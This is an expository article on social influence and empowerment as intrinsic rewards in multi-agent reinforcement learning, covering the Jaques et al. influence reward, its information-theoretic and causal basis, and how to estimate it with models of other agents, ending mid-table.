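# Rewarding Learning Agents for Influencing Each Other: Social Influence and Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation

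## Agents that learn together, and why they are given extra rewards

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Multi-agent reinforcement learning puts several agents in one environment, where they all learn at the same time. Researchers often add their own rewards to those the task provides. One family of added rewards, known as social influence and empowerment, depends on how an agent affects the other agents or how it could affect them. Defining these rewards requires the basic terms of reinforcement learning, along with some information theory and some of the theory of causation.

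### The Markov game

An agent acts in steps. At each step it observes something, picks an action and receives a number, the reward, which may be zero or negative. Its policy is the rule by which it picks: for every observation, a probability for each available action. Learning means adjusting the policy so that the return goes up, and the return is the sum of all rewards to come, with later ones counting for less:

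R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a common choice, a reward a hundred steps away counts about 37% as much as the same reward now.

With several agents, the setting is a Markov game. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) defines it for two players, and *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) defines it for any number N. A Markov game consists of a set of states, a set of actions for each player, an observation function that determines what each player sees of each state, a transition function, and one reward function per player. At every step, all players choose their actions simultaneously. The transition function gives the probability of each possible next state given the current state and all players' actions,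 and each player's reward may also depend on everyone's actions. If all the reward functions are the same, the game is purely cooperative. In the games relevant here, each agent has its own reward.

Under partial observability, an agent sees only its observation, not the state. Situations that differ in something important can look alike, so memory helps. Amato (2024) warns in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that a policy based only on the latest observation can be arbitrarily worse than one that uses the history. Agents also have a reason to watch each other, since one may be reacting to something another cannot see.

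### Cleanup and Harvest

Two Markov games recur in work on influence. Hughes and colleagues describe both, and Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used them to test the best-known influence reward. Five agents move about a grid, each seeing a window of 15 by 15 cells. An apple pays +1 to the agent that collects it. Every agent also has a fining beam, which costs 1 to fire and takes 50 from whichever agent it hits, the price of fifty apples. (In the rules of Hughes and colleagues a miss is free.)

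In Cleanup, apples grow in a field fed by a river some distance away. At each step, there is a 50% chance that more waste appears in the river, until waste covers 40% of it. Apples grow more slowly as waste builds up, and stop growing at 40%. Each episode starts at that level, so an agent has to leave the field and clean the river before any agent can eat. Agents get no reward for cleaning.

In Harvest, whether an apple grows back depends on how many other apples remain within two cells of the empty spot. The chance per step is 5% with three or more neighbours, 2% with two, 0.5% with one and zero with none. So a spot with three or more neighbours refills in about 20 steps on average, a spot with one takes about 200, and a patch that the agents have stripped bare stays bare for the rest of the 1,000-step episode.

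Both games are sequential social dilemmas, a term Leibo and colleagues introduced to extend the Prisoner's Dilemma to games in which cooperating is a long course of behaviour rather than a single move. C(k) is the average payoff of the cooperators when k of the N agents cooperate, and D(k) is that of the defectors. In a dilemma, all agents do better if everyone cooperates than if nobody does, C(N) > D(0), and a cooperator does better among cooperators than among defectors who exploit it. Agents must also have a motive to defect. This may be greed, when defecting gives a higher payoff than cooperating while most of the others cooperate, or fear, when it does so while few of them cooperate. The Prisoner's Dilemma has both motives.

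Cleanup is a public goods problem. An agent earns more by staying among the apples as long as others clean, but if every agent does this, none of them earns anything. Harvest is a commons problem. The agent that takes the last apple of a patch gets the whole benefit at once, while the group loses all the apples that would have grown there. Hughes and colleagues tested this reasoning by training agents under altered rules, barring some from thinly stocked areas in Harvest and removing the ability to clean from some in Cleanup. They then compared what cooperators and defectors earned at each level of cooperation, and in both games the payoffs had the shape that defines a social dilemma. The games are still in use, and *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt them to run on graphics processors.

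The usual score for a group is its collective return, the sum of all agents' rewards from the task over an episode. It does not measure how evenly those rewards are distributed among the agents.

### Why learning beside other learners is hard

For any one agent, the others are part of the environment. Amato points out that if the others kept their policies fixed, the agent would face an ordinary single-agent problem. But they are learning too, so the environment keeps changing. An agent in Cleanup may learn to stay in the field because two others keep the river clean, but this policy becomes worthless once those two also learn to stay in the field. The simplest method, in which each agent estimates the value of its own actions and ignores everyone else, may therefore never converge, though it often performs well in practice. Leibo and colleagues accept this difficulty as realistic, since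 people also have to adapt to others who are adapting.

Reward may also be sparse. Early in training, an agent acts more or less at random and can learn only from rewards it happens to find. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) used one maze in which the only reward was a single point for reaching a goal, and the best route from the farthest room took about 350 steps. An agent moving at random will hardly ever reach that goal. Cleanup has a milder form of this problem, because the first apple appears only after agents have removed enough waste, which earns them no reward.

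Another difficulty is credit assignment, which means working out which of many earlier actions earned a reward, and which agent took them. A Harvest agent that strips a patch gains a point immediately but loses out hundreds of steps later, when the connection is hard to detect. Giving every agent the group's total reward would align their interests, but each would then be rewarded for things it had no part in. Hughes and colleagues say this problem gets worse as the group grows. Their baseline agents, trained with a standard algorithm on their individual rewards, failed to find good outcomes for the group in either game.

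### Intrinsic reward

All the rewards so far are extrinsic, meaning that they come from the task. An intrinsic reward is one that the designer computes from the agent's behaviour or information and adds during training. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2019), in *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, borrow the distinction from psychology, where a student who does mathematics homework out of interest is intrinsically motivated and a classmate who does it for the grade is not. A learning agent simply maximizes the return on the sum of its extrinsic and intrinsic rewards, usually with a weight on the intrinsic reward.

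Curiosity is the familiar case. Pathak and colleagues train a network to predict the next situation from the present one and the agent's action, and they use the error as the reward:

intrinsic reward = (η/2) · ‖predicted next features − actual next features‖²

where η sets the scale. What the network already predicts well pays nothing, so the agent does best by going where its predictions fail. With this reward and no other, an agent crossed a good part of the first level of Super Mario Bros.

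A naive curiosity reward has a well-known flaw. It would keep an agent in front of a television showing white noise, because the noise never becomes predictable. Leaves moving in a breeze would have the same effect. Pathak and colleagues avoid this by predicting features instead of pixels. The features come from a second network, which has to infer the agent's action from two successive views. Leaves don't help with that inference, so the features exclude them. Pathak and colleagues also say the method should ignore other agents whose movements are hard to predict and irrelevant to the agent's goals. An influence reward, by contrast, rewards an agent for affecting how other agents behave.

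Amato observes that intrinsic rewards may also bias learning, and that agents perform worse with rewards that suit the task badly than with no added rewards. He advises trying a standard method first.

How an intrinsic reward can be computed depends on what information is available during training. Centralized training can use every agent's policy, state and reward, although the agents later act on their own observations. Under independent training, each agent learns only from its own observations, actions and rewards. Centralized training is much more popular, but according to Amato the two approaches often perform similarly, and centralized training is sometimes worse. Measuring influence requires knowing how another agent would have responded to a different action. A centralized algorithm can look this up in that agent's policy, while an independent learner has to predict it.

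### Measuring uncertainty and dependence

Influence rewards are made of quantities from information theory, and coins are enough to explain them.

Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is. For outcomes with probabilities p(x) it is

H = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

in bits, or in nats if the logarithm is the natural one. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits, and a coin with two heads has none.

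KL divergence (for Kullback and Leibler) measures how far one probability distribution P lies from another, Q:

D(P‖Q) = Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x)/q(x)]

The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are the same. It is 0.53 bits from the nine-in-ten coin to a fair one and 0.74 bits in the other direction. Because the order matters, the divergence is not a distance in the everyday sense.

Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another: I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X), where H(Y|X) is the entropy remaining in Y once X is known. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin, then places a second coin beside it with the same side up nine times in ten. The second coin has an entropy of 1 bit to someone who has seen neither coin. Seeing the first coin reduces this to 0.47 bits, so the mutual information is 0.53 bits.

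That number also appeared earlier because mutual information is an average of KL divergences. For each outcome of the first coin, we compute the divergence from the second coin's probabilities given that outcome to its overall probabilities, and then we average over the outcomes. Jaques and colleagues use this identity to connect their influence reward, which is such a divergence, with the mutual information between two agents' actions.

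### Seeing, doing and imagining

Mutual information is symmetric. It is 0.53 bits whichever coin we start from, even though only the second was a copy. It could be just as large if a hidden third coin had determined both. Mutual information therefore shows that two things are related, but not whether either affects the other.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about cause into three levels, which the note *3 layer causal hierarchy* explains with everyday examples. The first level is observation, such as asking what a symptom reveals about a disease. The second is intervention, such as asking whether my headache will go away if I take aspirin. The third is the counterfactual, which concerns a case that has already happened, such as asking whether the aspirin stopped my headache or it would have gone away anyway.

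Two agents in Cleanup might turn towards the apple field on the same step. Observation may show that the second usually turns when the first does, but perhaps only because both see the apples. To intervene, an experimenter would make the first agent turn regardless of what it saw, do so in many situations, and record how the second generally behaves. The counterfactual question is how probable each of the second agent's actions would have been on this particular step if the first had stood still instead, with the second's view and memory unchanged.

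*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* contains a theorem that data from one level almost never suffice to answer questions at a higher one. The boundary between the top two levels is disputed. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, whose objection *Multiteam semantics for interventionist counterfactuals* (2023) discusses, holds that the definition of an intervention already involves counterfactual reasoning. Counterfactual questions are far easier to answer for trained agents than for headaches. A simulator can store what every agent saw and remembered at each step and then substitute a different action, whereas nobody can rerun yesterday afternoon without the aspirin.

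An influence reward is larger the more an agent's action changes what another agent was going to do. Researchers train the agent on this reward and see what it learns.

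## Causal influence of one agent's action on another's

Jaques and colleagues measure influence by comparing two versions of the influencee's policy at a single step. One is conditioned on the action the influencer just took, and the other is averaged over all the actions it could have taken. The influencer's reward increases with the difference between them.

### The reward, term by term

At each step the influencer receives

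r = α · e + β · c

where e is the extrinsic reward, c is the influence reward, and α and β are weights that the designer sets. The influence reward has one term for each influencee:

c = Σ D( p(b | a, z) ‖ p(b | z) )

Here a is the action the influencer took, and b stands for the actions open to the influencee. The letter z stands for the influencee's situation: what it sees at this step, and what its network remembers from earlier ones. D is the KL divergence. The first distribution, p(b | a, z), is the influencee's policy once it knows a. The second is its marginal policy,

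p(b | z) = Σ p(b | a′, z) · p(a′ | z)

in which the sum runs over every action a′ open to the influencer, including the one it took, and p(a′ | z) is the probability that it takes that action.

To compute this, the training program runs the influencee's network several times on the same view and memory, changing only the influencer's action. It averages the resulting probabilities and compares the average with the probabilities given the influencer's real action. The action the influencee then takes does not affect the reward.

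The influencee's memory has to be part of z. If both agents saw apples three steps ago and turn towards them now, a calculation that left out this memory would count the influencee's turn as an effect of the influencer's action, even though the influencee would have turned anyway.

The basic version of the method also requires the influencee to know the influencer's action before choosing its own, so influencers act first within each step, and an agent cannot be both influencer and influencee. It requires centralized training as well, because the program reads the influencee's policy directly.

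### A worked example

An influencer can move or stay. If it moves, the influencee goes left with probability 0.9 and right with probability 0.1. If it stays, the probabilities are reversed.

Suppose first that the influencer moves half the time. The marginal policy is then an even split, and moving earns

0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats

By symmetry, staying earns the same reward. With β at 0.2, close to the weights in the best basic runs of Jaques and colleagues (0.146 in Cleanup and 0.224 in Harvest), this equals about 7% of the reward for an apple. That is small, but an influencer can collect it at every step.

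If the influencer instead moves 90% of the time and the influencee responds exactly as before, the marginal probability of going left rises to 0.9 · 0.9 + 0.1 · 0.1 = 0.82. The influencer earns only 0.025 nats for moving, which barely shifts the influencee from that average, but 1.238 nats for staying, about fifty times as much, because staying shifts the influencee much further. Weighted by how often the influencer takes each action, the average is 0.9 · 0.025 + 0.1 · 1.238, or about 0.146 nats.

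Rare actions therefore receive the most reward, even though the influencee responds just as strongly to common ones. *Decomposing information into copying versus transformation* (2019) treats the same quantity as a case of Bayesian surprise, the amount by which a message changes a receiver's beliefs. There too, the beliefs before the message depend on how often the sender uses each message. An agent that learns from this reward will stay more often because staying is rewarded more, but the difference shrinks as staying becomes common. The agent stops shifting toward staying when both actions give a reward of 0.368 nats. That is also the highest average reward that any mix of the two actions can reach with this influencee. Information theorists call this maximum the capacity of the channel, and empowerment is based on it.

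### Why the average is mutual information

The worked averages, 0.368 and 0.146, are the mutual information between the two agents' actions. The proof takes three steps. Start with the expected reward for one influencee in a fixed situation z, weighting each action of the influencer by its probability:

Σₐ p(a | z) · Σ_b p(b | a, z) · log [ p(b | a, z) / p(b | z) ]

The two probabilities in front of the logarithm multiply to give the joint probability p(a, b | z). Inside the logarithm, multiply the top and bottom of the fraction by p(a | z), which turns the top into the joint probability as well:

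Σ p(a, b | z) · log [ p(a, b | z) / ( p(a | z) · p(b | z) ) ]

This is the definition of the mutual information I(A; B | z). Training samples the influencer's actions from its policy over many episodes instead of computing the whole sum, and the average reward approaches the mutual information.

With several influencees, the expected reward is the sum of the separate mutual informations, so an influencer whose one action sends four agents left is rewarded four times for the same signal. The identity also describes the average reward under given policies, but all the policies keep changing during training. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that whether a trained agent comes to maximize mutual information depends on how learning unfolds.

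### Paying for the action or for the average

A designer could use mutual information itself as the reward, which would give the influencer 0.146 nats at every step of the second example, whether it moved or stayed. Jaques and colleagues chose the single-action term instead, for two reasons. It measures the effect of one agent's particular action on another, whereas mutual information is symmetric. They also believed it would be easier to learn from, because it solves a credit assignment problem. An agent that gets 1.238 for staying and 0.025 for moving can tell which action made the difference.

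Neuroscientists faced the same choice when they wanted to measure how much a single stimulus contributes to the information in a neuron's response. *Quantifying the information transmitted in a single stimulus* traces the KL term to the information theorist Robert Fano and calls it stimulus-specific surprise. It is the only way of dividing up mutual information by stimulus that never gives a negative value, but it does not add up properly over a sequence of observations.

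The main alternative rewards a reduction in uncertainty, measured as the entropy of the marginal policy minus the entropy of the policy given the action. *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (2010) describes this measure as additive but sometimes negative. In the second example, the reward would be 0.471 − 0.325 = 0.146 nats for either moving or staying, so the rarer action would no longer get a larger reward. But this measure would penalize an influencer for making a predictable agent hesitate, even though that is also a change in behaviour. The KL term rewards every change, but the reward depends on how often the influencer takes each action.

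Jaques and colleagues also tried other ways of comparing the two policies. Pointwise mutual information looks only at the action b that the influencee actually took:

pmi = log [ p(b | a, z) / p(b | z) ]

In the first example, an influencer that moves gets a reward of 0.588 nats if the influencee then goes left and −1.609 nats if it goes right. The average is still 0.368, so the link with mutual information still holds, but the individual rewards are noisier and can be negative. A negative reward means only that the influencee did something the influencer's action had made less likely.

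Jensen-Shannon divergence is the average of the two policies' KL divergences from their midpoint. It is symmetric and never exceeds ln 2, or 0.693 nats, while the KL term has no fixed upper bound. The table gives both in nats for the worked example.

| How often the influencer moves | Action taken | KL divergence | Jensen-Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | move or stay | 0.368 | 0.102 |
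| 90% | move | 0.025 | 0.007 |
| 90% | stay | 1.238 | 0.292 |

Capping the reward with Jensen-Shannon divergence shrinks the largest rewards, but the rare action still earns far more than the others. The proof also no longer holds, because the average reward is no longer the mutual information between the actions. In the basic experiment, the best settings used Jensen-Shannon divergence in Cleanup and pointwise mutual information in Harvest. KL divergence did best only in the later experiments with messages and learned models. Jaques and colleagues conclude that the choice of measure makes little difference in practice. If so, the method's success cannot depend on the average reward exactly equaling mutual information.

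### Predictable influencers and the ceiling on influence

If the influencer is certain to move, the marginal policy is just the influencee's response to moving. It then equals the conditional policy, so the reward is zero, however strongly the influencee would have reacted to another action. The influencer therefore has to keep its behaviour varied to continue earning the reward.

Whether a predictable influencer earns any reward depends on whose knowledge makes it predictable. Take an agent that moves when it sees an apple and stays when it does not. Its action is fully predictable to anyone who shares its view, so it would earn nothing if the marginal policy were weighted by its own action probabilities. An influencee that cannot see the apple does not know which action to expect, so either action is informative. Jaques and colleagues condition the weights on the influencee's observation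 in their main formula, but in their proof they refer only to all relevant background variables. A reliable signaller can earn a large reward under the main formula, but it earns nothing if the background variables include its own view.

A designer could avoid the problem by weighting all counterfactual actions equally. An influencer that always moved would then earn 0.368 nats per step in the example, although the mutual information is zero. It would also have no reason to vary its actions.

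The average reward cannot exceed the entropy of the influencee's action, because knowing the influencer's action cannot remove more uncertainty than there was. By symmetry, it cannot exceed the entropy of the influencer's action either. These limits apply to each influencee separately, and only to averages. In the second example, the influencer's entropy is 0.325 nats and the influencee's is 0.471, yet a single act of staying has a reward of 1.238. A single reward has a looser limit, −ln p(a | z), because the action the influencer actually took always contributes its own share to the marginal policy. For an action with probability 0.1, that limit is 2.303 nats.

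### A reward without a sign

The worked example does not specify what lies to the left. The influencer would receive 0.368 nats whether it was a field of apples or an agent about to fire its fining beam, because KL divergence does not measure whether the influencee is better off. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) says that an agent receives this reward for affecting others "regardless of whether this benefits itself or its targets".

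Jaques and colleagues tested the reward in a small environment where large influence happened to be helpful. One agent starts trapped in a box, and another can either open the box or spend its time eating apples, which never run out. Agents rewarded only for eating apples never opened the box. With the influence reward, the free agent opened it in 88% of episodes, usually within the first few steps, and its influence reward spiked when it did so. The test shows that the reward can encourage an action with a large effect, but not that it favors helping, because the environment had no equally powerful way to do harm. Shutting a free agent in a box would also change what that agent did next, so the reward could encourage that too.

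They acknowledge that an agent may be able to influence another in a non-cooperative way, and say that the outcome may depend on the environment and on the balance between α and β. The influence reward does not favor cooperation over coercion, so any reason to avoid coercion must come from the extrinsic reward, as when coercion leaves the influencer with fewer apples.

Whether influence helps or harms the other agent has to be determined separately. *PIMAEX* (2025) adds a term that multiplies the influence on another agent by that agent's reward, so the influencer shares in the gain or loss it helped to cause. This requires access to the other agent's reward, which Jaques and colleagues had set out to avoid.

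### Does influence make learning less noisy?

The agents in these experiments learn by policy gradients. The training program uses sampled episodes to estimate which small change to an agent's network would raise that agent's return, then makes that change. The estimates are noisy, partly because the return depends on what the other agents happened to do. Jaques and colleagues argue that the influence reward can reduce this noise by making agents' actions depend on one another. They reason that a quantity's variance when something else is known is no greater than its overall variance.

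That inequality holds on average, but it compares the influencee's uncertainty with and without knowledge of the influencer's action under a single set of policies. The claim is about two sets of policies, one trained with the influence reward and one without. An influencer's gradient benefits when the influencee is predictable given the influencer's action. Influence is the influencee's total uncertainty minus the uncertainty that remains once that action is known, so it can grow because the total grows. An influencee that always goes left adds no noise, but the influence on it is zero. In the worked example, the influence is 0.368 nats, and 0.325 nats of uncertainty remain. The influence reward also adds its own noise when it is 0.025 on one step and 1.238 on another.

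The claim that variance grows with the number of agents also needs care. In support, Jaques and colleagues cite *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu and colleagues, 2017). That paper analyzes a game in which N agents each choose 0 or 1 at random and all receive a reward of 1 only if they all choose 1. In this game, the variance of the gradient estimate falls as N rises, but the gradient itself shrinks faster than the noise. The chance that a single sample points the right way is therefore 0.5 to the power N, or a quarter for two agents and about one in a thousand for ten.

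*Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Kuba, Wen and colleagues, 2021) compares an agent trained with a centralized critic, a network that estimates returns from everyone's actions, with an agent whose critic considers only its own actions. The centralized critic adds variance to the agent's gradient estimates, and the paper's upper limit on that added variance rises in proportion to the number of other agents.

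Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2024) prove in *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that, when critics are accurate, a centralized critic never lowers the variance of the gradient. The usual view is that it does, since it can take the other agents' choices into account, and *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still gives this view. Lyu and colleagues illustrate their result with a game in which one agent picks cereal or pickles and the other picks milk or vodka at random. Cereal with milk earns a reward of 3, pickles with vodka earns 1, and the other combinations earn nothing. A critic that takes only the first agent's choice as input always values cereal at 1.5. One that takes both choices values it at 3 or 0, depending on the other agent's random pick, and this adds variance to the gradient. In practice critics are not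 accurate, and a centralized one may be easier to train. Lyu and colleagues found no significant difference in performance on most of the benchmarks they tried.

Influence could reduce variance in the breakfast game. If the second agent saw the first agent's choice and chose milk 90% of the time when the first chose cereal, the variance of the centralized critic's values for cereal would drop from 2.25 to 0.81. But it would drop to zero if the second agent always chose milk, and then there would be no influence. So the claim may hold in particular games, but it does not follow from the definition of the reward. Jaques and colleagues measured returns but not the variance of the gradients, so their experiments do not test the claim.

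### Correlation, concern for others and shaping

Two agents that turn towards the apples together only because both see them are correlated, but the influencer earns nothing for it.

A dependence can also exist without showing up in predictions. *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect* (Lizier and Prokopenko, 2008) studies cellular automata, rows of cells that switch on or off simultaneously according to a fixed rule. Under one such rule, large regions repeat the same pattern every four steps. A cell's own past is enough to predict its next state there, so knowing its neighbour's state adds almost nothing, even though changing that state would change the cell. Over the whole run, the neighbour on the left added 0.080 bits to a prediction from the cell's past, while its causal effect was 0.523 bits on a measure based on interventions.

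The influence reward falls between these two measures. It substitutes actions, as an intervention does, but weights them by how likely the influencer was to take them. A positive reward is evidence of a causal effect, provided z contains everything that could confound the comparison, but a reward of zero does not rule one out. For example, if two agents in Cleanup took turns at the river in a perfectly regular routine, each might depend completely on the other, yet the reward would be zero because their actions would be entirely predictable.

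Influence is also separate from concern for another agent's reward. A prosocial agent, in the version Jaques and colleagues trained for comparison, receives its own reward plus a fraction η of everyone else's, so it benefits when another agent finds an apple even if it did nothing to help. An influencer is rewarded for changing what another agent does, even if that agent gets less reward as a result. *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (2024) takes a middle position by measuring how an agent's action changes another's expected return and using that as the basis for returning favours. By this measure, an agent that cleans the river has a large effect on the returns of those in the field, even if they carry on eating as before and their actions are unaffected.

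Finally, an agent may affect how another learns. Jaques and colleagues contrast their method with LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), in which an agent models how its own policy will alter the updates to another agent's network and accounts for this in its own learning. The influence reward treats the influenced agent's network as fixed and compares its responses at a single step. If one agent in Harvest fines another, the influence reward can capture the fined agent turning away on the next move, but not its learning to avoid the patch after a thousand such fines. LOLA is designed to anticipate that kind of change.

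## Estimating influence when the other agent's policy is hidden

The centralized method uses the influencee's policy directly. An agent that trains independently has no access to that policy, so it must learn how the others respond by observing them.

### Who acts first

The basic method makes influencers act first because if two agents' choices in the same step each depended on the other's, neither network could run first. Jaques and colleagues avoided this problem by splitting their five agents into influencers and influencees. Influencees received the influencers' actions as input even when the influencers were out of sight. Between one and four agents could be influencers, and the best runs had one in Cleanup and three in Harvest.

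The alternative is to measure how agent A's action affects what agent B does one step later. No agent then has to act first, and A and B can influence each other. Because the environment changes between the two actions, taking the apple B was heading for or blocking B's way also counts as influence.

### The model of other agents

To train agents independently, Jaques and colleagues gave each one a model of other agents (MOA), a network that predicts the others' next actions. The MOA and the agent's policy network share a convolutional layer, which processes the image of the surroundings. After that layer, each has its own fully connected layers and its own LSTM, a recurrent layer that carries memory from step to step. The MOA takes as input the agent's own view and all agents' latest actions, and outputs a probability for each action that every other agent could take next.

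The model learns by comparing its predictions with what the other agents do. Its cross-entropy loss is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the action the other agent took. If it gave "left" a probability of 0.9 and "right" 0.1, the loss is 0.105 when the other agent goes left and 2.303 when it goes right. Reducing the average loss brings the predicted probabilities closer to the real frequencies. Training requires seeing the other agents' actions, but not their networks or rewards.

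The agent computes its influence reward by running the model with its real action and with each action it could have taken instead, then comparing the predictions as in the centralized version. It adds the result to its extrinsic reward without any central program.

For agents with the influence reward, the best weight on the prediction loss was about 15 in Cleanup and 11 in Harvest, compared with 1.3 and 1.7 for agents that had the same model but no influence reward. This difference is consistent with a greater need for accurate predictions when the reward depends on them. Agents with the influence reward also achieved higher collective returns than the comparison agents.

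### Influence out of view

Predictions are less accurate for agents the influencer cannot see. Jaques and colleagues therefore gave the reward only while the influencee was in the influencer's field of view, a restriction they had not needed in the centralized version. In the best runs, they also trained the model only on the actions of visible agents.

This restriction gives agents a reason to stay close together. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge the side effect but consider it reasonable, since people also seek company. The restriction also distorts the measure of influence, because an agent cleaning the river in Cleanup affects what agents in the apple field can do but earns no influence reward for this if they are out of view. The comparison agents had no similar reason to stay close, so the experiment cannot separate the benefits of influence from those of proximity.

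### What the estimate must hold fixed

A causal diagram has an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. Confounding appears as a back-door path, which is a route from the influencer's action to the influencee's action that starts with an arrow pointing into the influencer's action. If apples appear where both agents can see them, one such path goes from the influencer's action back to its view and the state of the game, then forward through the influencee's view to the influencee's action. In the same-step version, holding the influencee's view and memory fixed blocks this path, because the apples can affect the influencee only through its view and memory.

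In the next-step version, the influencer does not know what the influencee will see or remember, so it holds its own inputs fixed instead. This prevents common causes of the two agents' actions from distorting the estimate, because such causes can affect the influencer's action only through what it saw or remembered. With those inputs fixed, the influencer's actions differ only because its policy chooses at random, and nothing else in the game affects that random choice.

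Jaques and colleagues say that holding the influencer's view fixed is enough to control for confounding. They give the model a memory and the influencee's latest action to improve its predictions. But as in the same-step version, the memory can also help control for confounding, because both agents may have seen something earlier that the influencer's current view doesn't show.

Another path is blocked as long as the model does not use the next state as an input. The influencer's action and the current state both affect the next state, which makes it a collider, a variable where two arrows meet. A collider blocks the path unless the analysis holds it fixed.

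Suppose the model received the next state, in which the river was clean. If the influencer had not cleaned it, the river was probably clean already. The influencer's action would then carry information about the earlier state, which may also have affected the influencee, and the estimate could wrongly count this association as influence. The estimate would also exclude real influence that works by changing the river. The influencee's next memory is also a collider, so the model must not receive it.

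### Luck and hidden variables

Estimating a counterfactual usually requires abduction, which means inferring the hidden conditions at the time from what happened. Jaques and colleagues can skip this step because they built all the networks and can store every input, but only the centralized version of their method avoids it fully. An independent influencer cannot see the influencee's memory, so its model has to average over what that memory might contain.

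The influence reward also avoids a harder problem by comparing probabilities instead of individual outcomes. Suppose an influencee tosses a coin and goes left half the time, whether the influencer moves or stays. Heads might always mean left, or it might mean left if the influencer moves and right if it stays. In the second case the influencer's action changes where the influencee goes every time, but the observed frequencies are the same as in the first, and the influence reward is zero in both.

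*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024) points out that many causal models can fit the same behaviour but imply different counterfactuals. *Causal Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also uses KL divergence, to compare an agent's policy before and after a change to a neighbour's action. It places this measure on the second level of Pearl's hierarchy, intervention, while Jaques and colleagues call theirs counterfactual. Their reward is specific to one recorded situation, but it does not measure what would have happened with the same random draw.

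Estimating what would have happened at an observed step under a different action requires recovering the noise in that step. *Look Back* (2026) infers this noise by running a learned model of the environment backwards, then replays the step with the same noise and a different action. Two independent simulations would differ in noise as well as action. The paper also proves that, under certain conditions, the error in the replayed outcome is at most a constant multiple of the model's errors.

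### Strangers, people and agents that are still learning

An influencer that meets a stranger has no network to query and no stored memory, and it may have too little past behaviour to train a model on. It still knows its own inputs, so it can estimate its average effect if it varies its actions and has enough data. An observer who uses recordings to estimate how two other agents affect each other may not know either agent's inputs.

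If the other agent is still learning, a model of it reflects how that agent used to respond. The same problem can arise under centralized training when one copy of a policy acts while another copy learns. *PIMAEX* therefore calculates influence on the acting side, where the policy still matches the behaviour.

With people, researchers often have only one observation of each situation. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2023), in *Agent-Specific Effects*, consider an AI that suggests treatments for sepsis and a clinician who can override it. They ask how much of a suggestion's effect on the patient comes from the clinician's response. They imagine the AI making a different suggestion and work out how the clinician would respond. They keep the AI's real actions but replace the clinician's real responses with these, and compare the patient's outcome with what really happened.

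Data alone cannot settle this in general. Triantafyllou and colleagues add an assumption called noise monotonicity, under which outcomes have a fixed order and a higher noise value never leads to a lower outcome. In the coin example, this rules out a coin whose meaning reverses. But the assumption is compatible with any observed behaviour, so data cannot disprove it. They tested the method in a simulated sepsis environment and report that it gave useful insights even where the assumption failed.

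In human social networks, friends often resemble each other in ways researchers cannot observe, and they share surroundings that affect them all. *Identification and estimation of causal peer effects using instrumental variables* (2025) cites Shalizi and Thomas's argument that adjusting for observed differences can therefore almost never give a reliable estimate of influence.

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Peer Effect Estimation in the Presence of Simultaneous Feedback and Unobserved Confounders*, estimate influence between friends who affect each other at the same time. Jaques and colleagues avoided this circularity by making influencers act first. Du and colleagues remove the feedback with a matrix transformation. To deal with hidden causes, they use the characteristics of friends of friends as an instrument, which is something that changes the friends' behaviour but can affect the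 person only through the friends. This works only if those characteristics are unrelated to the hidden causes, which is doubtful if everyone lives in the same neighbourhood. Du and colleagues report better estimates than existing methods on two partly synthetic benchmarks and one real dataset.

Language models are easier to study because researchers can run them repeatedly even when their networks are hidden. In *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (2026), a model labels an item many times on its own and many times after seeing another model's answer. The shift in how often it chooses each label measures the influence. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) compares conversations in which one agent is prompted to influence another with conversations in which it is not. Some agents ignore the prompt and others try to influence without one, so the paper estimates the effect of the prompt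 separately from the effect of an attempt. One of its estimates of the attempt's effect uses the prompt as an instrumental variable.

### Errors in the model and the average

Jaques and colleagues warn that an inaccurate model makes the influence reward noisy. It can also create a reward where there is no influence, because KL divergence is never negative, so errors in opposite directions do not cancel. Suppose an influencee goes left half the time whatever the influencer does, but the model predicts 60% if the influencer moves and 40% if it stays. An influencer that moves half the time and stays half the time would earn 0.020 nats per step for influence it does not have. An agent maximizing this reward may seek situations where its model makes such errors.

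A model that predicts observed behaviour well may still predict counterfactuals poorly, because it only has data on responses to actions the influencer took. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) tests counterfactual predictions directly, although for goals instead of next actions. A model was given the first half of an agent's path and inferred what the agent wanted and believed. The researchers changed one of these inferences, had the model predict which goal the agent would now pursue, and made the same change in a simulator. The model's first choice matched the simulator's in only 6–22% of cases. The simulator's goal was among the model's top five in 33–47% of cases, well above chance, and this held for agents the model had not seen before.

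Responses to actions the influencer rarely tries are especially hard to predict, because the model has seen few examples of them. In the previous section's example, the influencee goes left with probability 0.9 if the influencer moves and 0.1 if it stays, and the influencer moves 90% of the time. Suppose the model has learned the response to moving but still predicts left with probability 0.5 after staying. The table shows how this error changes the reward, in nats, when the average uses the influencer's own action probabilities and when it uses equal weights.

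| Action taken | Weights in the average | True reward | Estimated reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move | Influencer's policy | 0.025 | 0.007 |
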